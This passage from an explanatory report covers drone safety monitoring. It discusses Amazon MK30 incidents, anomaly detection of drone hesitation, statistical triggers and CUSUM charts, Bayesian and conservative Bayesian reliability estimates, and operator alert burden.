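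Suppose the filters flag 100 of the month's 5,000 flights and 40 of those have a real problem. Reviewing flagged flights can't show how many problems the filters missed, so the analyst also reviews 100 of the other 4,900 and finds a problem in two. At that rate, the filters missed about 98 problem flights and caught only 40 of roughly 138, or 29%. The estimate is rough because it rests on two flights, and the 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 12 to 345.

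The sample can also reveal new kinds of problem. If a problem affects 1% of unflagged flights, the chance of including at least one affected flight is 63% in a review of 100 flights and 95% in a review of 300. Watching 100 ten-minute flights at normal speed takes about 17 hours, which even a small company can manage each month.

### Hesitation in a drone's control signals

Anomaly-detection software can automate part of the search. It learns from past flights what normal operation looks like and scores how far each new flight deviates from it, so nobody has to define every event in advance.

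In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a drone's hesitation is a sign of danger. They simulated more than 5,000 flights with PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, and its obstacle-avoidance software. A search program placed two box-shaped obstacles in the drone's way and kept adjusting them to make the passage harder. They simulated each layout nine or ten times because small random differences could change the drone's path.

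Three of the researchers then labelled 731 of the flights from plots of the drone's path, and the majority decided each label. They called a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or within 1 to 3 metres on a path with a high risk of collision. They called a flight uncertain if the drone moved erratically, as if switching between routes.

To detect uncertainty automatically, Khatiri and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Its only input was the heading that the avoidance software commanded, in five-second windows. They trained it on stretches of flight where the drone stayed well clear of obstacles, so it learned to reconstruct normal patterns accurately. A large reconstruction error therefore indicates an unusual pattern. The alarm used the average error over four windows, because an ordinary turn at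 a waypoint also causes a brief spike in the error.

Heading was informative because the simulated drone had only one camera, which faced forward, so it had to turn to look for a way through. A drone with cameras on every side might hesitate without turning, so a company would need to find out which signal reveals hesitation in its own aircraft.

The autoencoder detected uncertainty well, with at least 90% of its alarms correct in both sets of test flights, but it predicted unsafe flights less well. In the table below, precision is the share of alarms that occurred on unsafe flights, and recall is the share of unsafe flights that had an alarm.

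| | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
| Uncertain flights | 32 | 166 |
| Flights both uncertain and unsafe | 16 | 123 |
| Precision in predicting unsafe flights | 43% | 74% |
| Recall in predicting unsafe flights | 52% | 87% |
| Average time from first warning to within 1 m of an obstacle | 50.2 s | 42.4 s |

The study's summary lists up to 74% precision, up to 87% recall and up to 50 seconds of warning, but no single test set produced all three. The set with the longest warnings had much lower precision and recall. It was also more varied, so its figures may better indicate how the method would perform in unfamiliar conditions.

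The warning times were also long in large part because the drone was moving slowly. At the first warning it was on average about 3.5 metres from the obstacle. If it took 50 seconds to come within 1 metre, it must have spent most of that time hovering and turning. A delivery drone cruising at 30 metres per second would cover 1.5 kilometres in the same time, and could reach an obstacle long before it showed any hesitation.

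Precision would be far lower on ordinary deliveries, because so few of them are unsafe. In both test sets, the alarm went off on about 10% of the safe flights. If 5 of the company's 5,000 monthly flights were unsafe, then at the second set's rates the alarm would flag about four of them and some 520 safe flights, for a precision below 1%. Real routes are easier than layouts designed to cause trouble, so there should be fewer false alarms in practice. Only 39 of the 17,191 training windows, which came from easy stretches of flight, exceeded the alarm threshold, but the researchers had looked at those same windows when choosing the threshold.

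Across the two sets, 59 flights were uncertain but safe. They count as false alarms if the aim is to predict danger, but they can still be useful in a review. In the simulations, the same layout could end safely on one run and badly on another. A drone that hesitated between two obstacles and got through might have hit one if it had turned slightly differently. A company flies each delivery only once, so it will usually have only the safe outcome to learn from. Some hesitation is harmless, since a drone may be looking for a clear path as its designers intended. But if drones hesitate on 8 of 30 flights past the same tree, someone should investigate why.

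Another 24 flights were unsafe because the drone flew too close to an obstacle, although it chose its route without visible hesitation. Even a perfect detector of hesitation would miss such flights, because the software can settle on a wrong decision without hesitating, for example when it does not detect an obstacle.

The simulations had no wind and no moving obstacles, and Khatiri and colleagues have yet to test the method on real flights. A company could use the method to rank completed flights for review but should not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that a flight was safe.

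### Amazon's altitude readings in Oregon and Arizona

Amazon's delivery drones provide real events on which to try this kind of review. The current model, the MK30, takes off vertically, cruises like an aeroplane and drops its parcel from about 13 feet (4 metres). Between December 2024 and November 2026, it was involved in three crashes at a test range, a pause in operations over dust, two collisions with a crane and two cable strikes. Public accounts include only fragments of Amazon's flight data, so any view of what the company's records could have revealed is partly inference.

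On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 drone was coming in to land at the company's test range in Oregon when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres) and fell to the ground. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) carries Bloomberg's account, based on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Faulty lidar readings had caused the software to register the drones as already on the ground. According to the NTSB, a software update had made the sensors more prone to false readings in rain.

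Rain may not have been the trigger. Bloomberg describes a light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. In both accounts, the drones had wrong altitude readings and were running changed software.

Before the flights, Amazon knew that it had changed the software and that a drone shuts off its motors when it registers a landing. An engineer could have asked what would happen if a drone registered a landing in mid-air. The previous model had an extra safeguard, two metal switches that closed on contact with the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, that model confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed.

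Records of earlier flights might have shown the aircraft briefly registering a landing while still high in the air, with the error clearing before the motors stopped. An analyst could also have compared lidar height with another measure of height, separately for each software version and for wet and dry days. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether these warning signs existed. If the fault first appeared on 16 December, no review of earlier flights would have found it.

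The claim that the old switches would have prevented the crashes is partly hindsight. Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading, and a spokesperson said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. She added that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models. Recalling the second drone after the first one fell could have set off the same failure, because the fault struck as the drones came in to land.

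Amazon suspended its commercial drone deliveries in January 2025 and said the Oregon crashes were not the "primary reason". It said dust at its operation near Phoenix, Arizona, could interfere with the sensors and, in "extremely rare cases", make the altitude data inaccurate. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing systems on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. According to Claims Journal, Amazon said it now used several sensor inputs so that a single bad lidar reading could no longer cause an accident.

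Of the events in the series, the pause most resembles a company acting in time on a weak signal. By then, events in Oregon had already shown what a false altitude reading could do. FLYING reports that Amazon discovered the dust problem after flying in the desert, which suggests that the company learned something in service that it had missed in testing. Neither account links dust to a crash, and nobody can know whether one would have happened without the pause.

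### The crane collisions in Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s making deliveries in Tolleson, Arizona, hit the same construction crane. Nobody was hurt. The times below come from the NTSB's accounts, reproduced in *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the site |
| 06:58 | An Amazon ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and sees no obstruction |
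| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves Amazon's base |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

The drones were planned to fly at about 200 feet (61 metres), and the crane's operator said the top of the crane was at about 197 feet. Visibility was good and the wind was calm, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search tool for the board's records. The tool lists the account of the first collision as a factual report, and the account gives no probable cause.

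Amazon's ground crews scanned the area once in the morning and again around midday. Amazon therefore knew beforehand that an obstacle raised just after the first scan could stand for several hours before the next. The scan times and the fact that cranes go up during the working day were enough to show this without flight data.

Records could have shown how often the gap mattered. A company can compare each midday scan with the morning one and count the new obstacles that reach the height of its routes. If the example company found one on 2 days in 100, it would know that its morning scan went out of date before midday about once every 50 flying days, even if all the flights on those days ended well.

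The first drone's own flight track would have given a reviewer little evidence of a problem. The drone held its heading at about 200 feet until the recording stopped roughly 150 feet short of the crane, or about a second and a half away at cruising speed. Its path showed no hesitation, as in the 24 simulated flights that were unsafe without visible uncertainty.

No one could have singled out that morning and that crane in advance. The second collision is harder to excuse as unforeseeable, because the second drone left the base more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. If a drone suddenly stops sending data mid-route, that is a good reason to hold the next flight on that route until someone knows why. The NTSB's accounts do not cover what Amazon's staff could see at the time, so it is unclear whether they had enough information to act.

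Amazon told reporters that its internal review had found no problem with the drones or their supporting technology. Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* reports that the company also introduced extra visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. These views are compatible if "technology" means the equipment, since every component may have worked as designed while the operation relied on a scan nearly three hours old.

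### The cable strikes in Waco and Huntington Woods

Seven weeks later, on 18 November 2025, an MK30 delivered a parcel to a back garden in Waco, Texas, and clipped an internet cable as it took off. The drone then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which it looks for a clear spot and lands there. Its propellers were damaged, but nobody was hurt. Amazon reported the event to the authorities itself and paid for the cable's repair. The FAA opened an investigation, but according to FLYING, the NTSB classed the strike as a "non-action event" and did not investigate.

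On 20 November 2026, another MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, Michigan. The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, reports that the drone hit the cable while climbing away and lost a propeller. It came down on a neighbour's roof and became entangled in power lines, but nobody was hurt. *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that the customer watched it happen and realised that the drone was about to come up under the wire.

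Both drones were MK30s that hit a cable while climbing after a delivery, but no investigation has established a common cause. The FAA and the NTSB are still investigating the Michigan crash, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*. The strikes were a year apart at different sites, and Amazon may have changed the software in between. One drone might have failed to detect its cable, while the other detected it but misjudged the distance.

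Nine months before the Waco strike, an MK30 had crashed in a test of the same phase of flight. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes how Amazon's staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30 to make it descend. The MK30 hit the cart, came to rest, then took off again unexpectedly and crashed. The NTSB attributed the crash to a failure to keep clear of an obstacle. Amazon thus knew before Waco that its drones could hit objects near the delivery point. However, hitting a cart on the ground while descending to avoid another aircraft is a different problem from hitting a thin overhead cable while climbing away.

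Records of successful deliveries might have shown small clearances during the climb. A drone that descends past a cable without touching it and then hits it while climbing must have taken a different path up, unless the cable moved. The sideways distance between the two paths is easy to calculate for every delivery. Suppose the example company's drones usually climb within half a metre of their descent path but shift by 3 metres at one address, where wind comes round the side of the house. If a cable is 4 metres from the drop point, the margin there is 1 metre instead of the usual 3.5 metres, even though every delivery has succeeded.

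A thin cable may not appear in the drone's obstacle data, in which case the filters would miss it. A person watching video from a random sample of deliveries might notice the cable, and so might a customer, as happened in Michigan. A company could make it easy for customers to report wires near the delivery point before the drone's next visit.

Before the Waco strike, the distance between the two paths would have been one of dozens of plausible measures, and it stands out only in hindsight. Whatever its cause, the strike gave Amazon a reason to check completed deliveries for other climbs that had passed close to a wire. The public accounts do not show whether Amazon did this.

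After the Michigan crash, Amazon said that "incidents are extremely rare" and that it completes nearly 6,000 deliveries a day. Incidents may well be rare overall, but the daily figure is not enough to work out the risk from cables. It describes the service in November 2026, after a year of opening new markets, so multiplying it by 365 would probably overstate the year's deliveries. The calculation also needs the number of deliveries to places with a cable near the drone's path. If that were one delivery in ten, the rate of cable strikes at those addresses would be ten times the rate for the whole service.

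## Setting thresholds and updating the risk estimate

An operator needs a rule for separating real changes in incident counts from chance, and a way to calculate how much a real change adds to the risk of an accident. Monthly counts vary by chance alone, so a rise from 10 lost links one month to 14 the next is not as clear a reason to investigate as a drone hitting a cable.

### False triggers and missed changes

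Suppose the delivery company has grown to 10,000 flights a month. Its safety case still assumes one lost link per 1,000 flights, so it expects 10 a month, and it investigates whenever it counts 16 or more. If lost links occur independently and at a steady rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is *μ*, the probability of exactly *x* lost links in a month is

e^(−*μ*) *μ*^*x* / *x*!

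Adding this up for all counts of 16 or more gives 4.9% when the average is 10, so chance alone triggers an investigation in about one month in twenty. If the true rate doubles, the average becomes 20 and the probability of a trigger rises to 84%.

The 4.9% chance of a false trigger applies to each monthly check, so the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.951^12, or 45%. If the company had eight independent indicators like this one, it would get at least one false trigger in about a third of all months.

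A higher trigger causes fewer false alarms but misses more real changes:

| Trigger | False trigger in a month | At least one false trigger in a year | Trigger in a month if the rate rises by half | Trigger in a month if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.9% | 45% | 43% | 84% |
| 18 | 1.4% | 16% | 25% | 70% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 4% | 12% | 53% |

The right trigger depends on how many investigations the safety team can complete and how much harm a delay could cause. With a trigger of 20, the company would notice a doubled rate after about two months on average, and a 50% increase after about eight.

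The trigger also has to change with the number of flights. In a quiet month of 5,000 flights, a doubled rate of lost links produces only about 10 of them, and a fixed trigger of 16 would detect the increase less than 5% of the time.

### Thresholds from past data and from the safety case

Aviation often sets thresholds from an indicator's own history. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* takes the average and standard deviation of the preceding period and sets three alert levels at one, two and three standard deviations above the average. For a monthly Poisson count that averages 10, the standard deviation is about 3.2, so the levels are 13.2, 16.3 and 19.5. By chance alone, the count would exceed the first level in 14% of months, the second in 3% and the third in 0.3%.

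ICAO's worked example has only four annual rates (3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5). Their average is 3 and their standard deviation is 0.5, which puts the first alert level at 3.5. The rate had already reached that level in two of the four years. Four values are too few for a reliable standard deviation, which could easily be wrong by 40%.

A threshold based on recent data can also rise along with the risk. Suppose the company resets its levels every year while lost links increase by 20% a year. The monthly average rises from 10 to 12, then 14.4, then 17.3. In the fourth year, the second alert level is 22, so a typical month with 17 lost links raises no alert, although it would have exceeded the original trigger of 16.

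The safety case provides a fixed threshold. In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat derive limits for the components of driverless factory vehicles from a fault tree, a diagram for calculating the probability of a hazard from the probabilities of component failures. They increase one component's failure rate in the calculation until the hazard reaches its permitted probability, and that rate becomes the component's limit. In their example, the calculated probability that the vehicle loses obstacle detection is 7.36 in 100 million per hour, and the permitted probability is 10 in 100 million. The control system could therefore fail about 8.5 times as often as the engineers assumed before the hazard reached its permitted probability.

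Each limit is valid only while every other component performs as assumed. If two components both reached their limits, the hazard would exceed its permitted probability even though neither component had exceeded its own limit. The company should therefore check each observed rate against its limit and also recalculate the hazard's total probability from all the observed rates. Some limits are also too low to measure. The assumed rate for the control system is 4 failures in 10 trillion hours, so a single failure in any real fleet would put the observed rate above the limit.

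Who should choose the thresholds is also unsettled. Perren and colleagues note that a manufacturer can fit them closely to its own vehicles and routes, but the results are then hard to compare between companies. A regulator could set common thresholds for similar operations, but nobody yet understands well enough which differences in operating conditions affect risk. Perren and colleagues suggest that Britain could start with manufacturers' thresholds and move towards common ones as data accumulate.

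They also describe a way to check a threshold against experience. In their example, 10% of triggers are collisions, 60% are situations of clear risk such as near-collisions, and 30% are false. The indicator therefore yields seven times as many relevant events as counting collisions alone. If the other 90% were all false, it would yield no more relevant events than the collision count.

### Cumulative-sum charts

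A monthly trigger often misses slow change. If lost links rise by 20%, to an average of 12 a month, a trigger of 16 goes off in 16% of months. The company could count lost links over a longer period, and Perren and colleagues expect six to twelve months to be reasonable for finding trends. The company expects 120 lost links a year. A yearly trigger of 139 has a false-trigger rate of about 5% and catches the 20% rise about two-thirds of the time, but the company has to wait until the end of the year for the full count.

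A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence as it arrives. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, credits the method to Page and explains that charts that evaluate each point separately discard useful information from recent history. For example, six months with 14 lost links each would never reach a monthly trigger of 16, but a six-month total of 84 or more would occur by chance only about once in 500 times if the average were still 10 a month.

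The chart keeps a running sum *S* that starts at zero. Each month, the company adds that month's count *x* and subtracts a reference value *k*. If the result is negative, it resets the sum to zero:

*S* (new) = max(0, *S* (old) + *x* − *k*)

The company investigates when the sum reaches a set level, which JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* calls the decision interval. The reference value should lie between the expected count and the raised count that the company wants to detect. For a rise from 10 to about 14, a suitable value is 12. Suppose the company also sets the decision interval at 12 and records these counts:

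| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost links | 14 | 13 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Running sum | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 12 |

The chart triggers in month 7, although no single month reached 16. The sum last stood at zero just before month 1, which suggests looking for a cause from that point onward.

Comparing the CUSUM fairly with a monthly trigger requires similar false-trigger rates. A monthly trigger of 20 and this CUSUM each give a false trigger less than once in 20 years on average. The CUSUM waiting times below are approximate.

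| True monthly average | Average wait with a monthly trigger of 20 | Average wait with the CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 23 months | 10 months |
| 15 | 8 months | 4.5 months |
| 20 | 1.9 months | 2 months |

The CUSUM detects small, lasting changes much faster but has no advantage when the rate doubles. A company can run both, though this produces some extra false triggers. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports a similar difference on escalator maintenance records. Its CUSUM had crossed the alarm level by the 16th observation, even at a setting that gives one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. A chart that tested each point separately gave no alarm, even at a setting that gives one false alarm in 50 observations.

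*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that repeated checking also invalidates ordinary significance tests, because they assume the amount of data is fixed in advance. It recommends e-values, which are scores that average no more than 1 if nothing has changed. In that case, a score built up month by month has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the company checks it. A company with many indicators can average their e-values and still have a valid e-value, even when the indicators depend on one another.

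For lost links, the company could start the score at 1 and multiply it each month by e^(−5) × 1.5^*x*. This factor is the probability of the month's count, *x*, at an average of 15 divided by its probability at an average of 10. A count of 15 roughly triples the score, and a count of 10 cuts it to 39% of its previous value. A year at 10 a month would reduce the score to about 1 in 80,000, and if the rate then rose to 15 a month, the score would take more than a year to reach 20. The CUSUM avoids this delay by never falling below zero, but this also means it will eventually give a false trigger.

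### From a barrier's failures to the risk of an accident

A trigger shows that an indicator has probably moved, but not how much more likely an accident has become. Denney and Pai calculate this increase for their self-taxiing aircraft. The barrier that switches out the aircraft's neural network failed 8 of 32 flight tests before service.

A beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), models the unknown probability *p* that the barrier works. Its density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1), and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Setting *a* to the number of successes and *b* to the number of failures gives Beta(24, 8), with a mean of 0.75, as the prior, which is the estimate before any service data.

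The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the switch happens, and the barrier fails in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations. Denney and Pai count these failures against the original requirement. If the operator redefined failure to match the relaxed setting, the indicator could not detect the change.

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the new data. For a beta prior, this means adding the new successes and failures to the old ones. Six successes and four failures turn Beta(24, 8) into Beta(30, 12), and the mean falls from 0.75 to 0.714.

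The four failures also change the estimate of how often the aircraft needs the barrier. Denney and Pai reason that the runway markings must have been obscured on those four occasions, so they raise the probability of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%. In the bow-tie model, the two new estimates together raise the probability of running off the side of the runway from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000 taxi operations.

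Dividing the new probability by the approved one gives a risk ratio of 1.49, an increase of almost half. (This differs from the risk ratio for collision avoidance, which compares flights with and without the avoidance system.) Both probabilities fall within the same low-risk category, so a company that reported only the category would hide the increase. Denney and Pai take the unchanged category as a sign that the relaxed setting may be acceptably safe, and the ratio as a sign that risk is increasing.

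The probability of obscured markings rose by a third. The barrier's probability of failure rose from 25% to 28.6%, which by itself would raise the risk by at most 14%. An investigator who looked only at the switch would therefore miss most of the calculated increase in risk.

The example also counts the six uneventful operations inconsistently. It treats them as successes for the barrier, which implies the barrier was needed in all ten operations, but it counts obscured markings in only four. If the markings were obscured in four operations, the barrier was needed four times and failed each time, so its estimate should fall to 24/36, or 0.67, and the risk ratio becomes about 1.7. If the markings were obscured in all ten, the barrier's estimate stays at 0.714, but the probability of obscured markings rises to 9.5% and the ratio becomes about 2.1. The delivery company can avoid this problem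 by logging every occasion when a barrier had to act, whether or not it worked.

Denney and Pai then suppose that the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, which now works about 96% of the time. The estimated accident probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level and exceeds the safety target, even though no aircraft has left the runway. These figures imply that braking previously worked about 99.6% of the time. A drop of less than four percentage points in the success rate has therefore raised the probability of failure tenfold, from 0.4% to 4%, and the accident risk has risen tenfold with it. For this reason, the company should chart failures rather than successes for a highly reliable barrier.

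They also propose calculating the risk ratio at regular intervals and fitting a line to the results. An upward slope would be a sign of practical drift, even if each change were too small to alter the risk category.

### The limit of two failures in ten

Denney and Pai's indicator for the first barrier allows at most 2 failures in 10 operations. They derive this limit from the prior mean plus one standard deviation, 0.825, at which a barrier should succeed about 8 times in 10.

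A barrier that still works 75% of the time, exactly as in the tests, would breach the limit by failing 3 or more times in 10 operations about 47% of the time. Even one that works 82.5% of the time would breach it in about a quarter of all sets of ten. The limit makes some sense as a demanding test for validating a barrier, but a breach is weak evidence that the barrier has deteriorated.

A better threshold needs more data. The table compares several rules for a barrier that worked 75% of the time in testing.

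| Operations in which the barrier is needed | Failures that trigger an investigation | Chance of a false trigger | Chance of a trigger if the barrier now works only 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 47% | 95% |
| 10 | 6 | 2% | 38% |
| 20 | 9 | 4% | 75% |
| 40 | 16 | 3% | 92% |

Smaller declines take far more operations to detect. To catch a fall from 75% to 65% about four times in five, with a false-trigger rate near 5%, the operator would need around 125 operations.

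These figures count only operations in which the barrier had to act. If obscured markings occur in 5% of taxi operations, it takes 800 operations to collect 40 cases. The delivery company can collect data on its automatic return more easily, because ten lost links a month give it 40 tests in four months. If waiting for real failures takes too long, the company can test the barrier deliberately, for example by cutting the link to drones over an empty field, but a planned test may be less demanding than a real failure.

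### Clustered failures, changed software and hidden uncertainty

All of these probabilities assume independent events. Suppose lost links come in groups of five because one faulty mast affects several drones at once. Two outages a month still give an average of 10 lost links, but reaching 16 or more now takes at least four outages, which has a 14% chance instead of 4.9%. If the outage rate doubles, the trigger goes off 57% of the time instead of 84%. Clustering therefore makes both false alarms and missed increases more likely. Counting outages as well as lost links would reveal the cause.

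A company may not learn about this from published performance figures for control charts. According to *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023), most research papers assume that counts still follow a Poisson distribution after the change the chart is meant to detect. The company can check its own records by comparing the variance of its monthly counts with their average. The two are equal for a Poisson count, but in the faulty mast example the variance is five times the average.

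Software changes cause a different problem for Bayesian updating. Adding the ten taxi operations to the 32 tests treats them all as evidence about the same barrier, although the operator had just relaxed it. The ten operations alone suggest a success rate of 60%, but adding the older tests raises the estimate to 71%. If there had been 320 earlier tests with 80 failures, the same ten operations would have lowered the mean only from 75% to 74.5%. Thorough testing before a change can therefore hide the effect of the change. After a release, the company should show the new results separately before deciding how much weight to give the old ones.

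When data are sparse, a single number also overstates what is known. The distribution Beta(30, 12) puts the barrier's success rate between roughly 57% and 84%, with 95% probability. Before the four failures, the range was 59% to 88%. These ranges overlap too much for ten operations to show whether the barrier has got worse. The corresponding failure rates run from 16% to 43%, so the part of the accident risk that depends on this barrier varies almost threefold.

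Denney and Pai's software passes only the means through the model, and they plan to include the uncertainty later. They also warn that the binomial model behind the update may become unsuitable as more data arrive.

From *r* successes and *s* failures, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues calculate a belief of *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), a disbelief of *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and a separate uncertainty of 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). Six successes and four failures give a belief of 0.50, a disbelief of 0.33 and an uncertainty of 0.17. They also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence has persisted for a minimum period or number of observations, so that a company does not react to every bad week. However, their extra penalty for violations deliberately departs from Bayes' theorem, so the results are better suited to deciding whether to investigate than to calculating accident probability. The method also assumes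 that successive batches of data are independent.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Choosing a particular beta distribution as the prior commits an assessor to far more detail than any evidence supports, and when failures are rare, those details can decide the result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only statements the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the data are observed.

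Suppose the assessor has confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than a target *ε*, and wants to claim that it is no higher than a looser limit *L*. After *n* flights or miles without a failure, the worst case is a prior with only two possible rates. It puts probability *θ* on exactly *ε*, the worst rate that still meets the target, and the rest just above *L*. The confidence in the claim is then

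*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *L*)^*n*]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to automated cars, using the 2013 fatality rate of human drivers in the United States, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the benchmark. By the rule of three, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to give 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer needs only 69 million miles, while one who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

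The delivery company can use the same formula. If it starts out 80% confident that its accident rate is at most one in a million flights, about 32,000 accident-free flights give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 20,000. The rule of three requires 60,000 flights for the same claim. With a starting confidence of 50%, the formula also requires about 60,000, so the saving comes entirely from the earlier evidence, which has to justify the 80%. The method never supports a claim stricter than the original target of one in a million, however many flights follow.

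A single failure can reverse the conservative method's advantage over the classical one. For a limit of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles and one fatality during testing, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the classical method requires 243 million miles and the conservative method 3.88 billion. With one fatality, the worst-case prior is that the cars are either almost perfect or slightly worse than the limit. An almost perfect car is very unlikely to cause a fatality, so the fatality is strong evidence that the cars are slightly worse than the limit.

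Denney and Pai have not yet tried this method, but their barrier can serve as an example. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the barrier fails at most 25% of the time, and certain that it fails at least 10% of the time. After 4 failures in 10 operations, those beliefs are consistent with a confidence of anywhere from about 15% to close to 100% that the barrier fails at most 30% of the time. The beta distribution hid this range because it was only one of many possible priors. Only more data or better-justified beliefs can narrow the range.

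The method can also account for doubt about whether outcomes are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add a second unknown, the probability that one failure directly follows another. Salako and Muhammad show that if an assessor has any doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rises at first with a run of successes but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failure can mean that conditions stayed easy enough for poor software to succeed. Another 100,000 flights on the same calm route would therefore do little to settle the doubt, but flights in varied conditions might help.

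For software updates, Zhao and colleagues base the required mileage on the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles needed to support its own claim. With complete confidence, the new version needs no further miles. With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles without a fatality, and with 80%, about 170 million.

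The last figure is larger than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its strict target, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assign a separate confidence to the changed situation, 80% for driving in summer. Even so, when the car has completed 200 summer scenarios, 1,000 failure-free winter ones raise the final confidence only from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds little.

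An assessor can still misuse the method by reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit on the accident rate differs from the one that gives the highest expected number of accidents. Zhao and colleagues show that swapping them always makes the result too optimistic. If the delivery company wants both a confidence level for its safety case and an accident forecast for its insurer, it has to work out the worst-case prior separately for each.

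## Measuring and reducing alert burden

Analysts can count alerts, like lost links or near misses, but alerts also take up an operator's time and attention while the drones are still flying. This demand is called alert burden. Too many alerts can themselves be dangerous. In 2010 the press reported the death of a patient in an American hospital after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, the loss of sensitivity that comes from exposure to too many alarms, had contributed to the death (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*).

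### Measures of alert burden

The delivery company's safety case claims that operators can attend to every alert that needs action. Testing that claim takes several measures:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Alerts per operator-hour | Alerts presented to operators, divided by their hours on duty |
| Peak alerts | The most that one operator receives in any ten minutes |
| Simultaneous alerts | The most that one operator has open at once |
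| Handling time | The share of time on duty that operators spend on alerts |
| Share needing action | Alerts that called for action, divided by all alerts |
| Repeats | The share of alerts about a drone and condition already reported |
| Missed hazards | Hazards that raised no alert and came to light in some other way |

The first measure depends on who receives each alert. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 396,011 alarms from patient monitors over two months at three Swedish hospitals. At the two larger ones, an alarm sounded about every 30 seconds, which works out to 17 to 18 an hour for each nurse on duty. That figure divides the alarms among the nurses, but staff said neighbouring teams' alarms carried across open areas, so each nurse heard far more. If a drone alert sounds at every operator's desk, the company should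 count it once for each operator.

The share of alerts that need action is harder to measure, because operators' responses don't reliably show whether action was needed. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used the length of each alert and the controllers' responses to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances for en route air traffic controllers. But a controller may do nothing after an alert because they have already turned the aircraft, or because they overlooked a real conflict. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, avoided this problem by filming hospital rooms. They counted an alarm as actionable if staff intervened or consulted a colleague, or if staff should have done so but missed or misread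 the alarm.

The company should also separate false alerts from nuisance alerts. A false alert reports a condition that does not exist, while a nuisance alert is correct but requires no action. Drew and colleagues checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. The correct alarms included 168 for a dangerously fast rhythm, but 93% of those episodes were too short to need treatment. A better sensor could remove the false alarms but would still detect the short episodes.

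### Floods that averages hide

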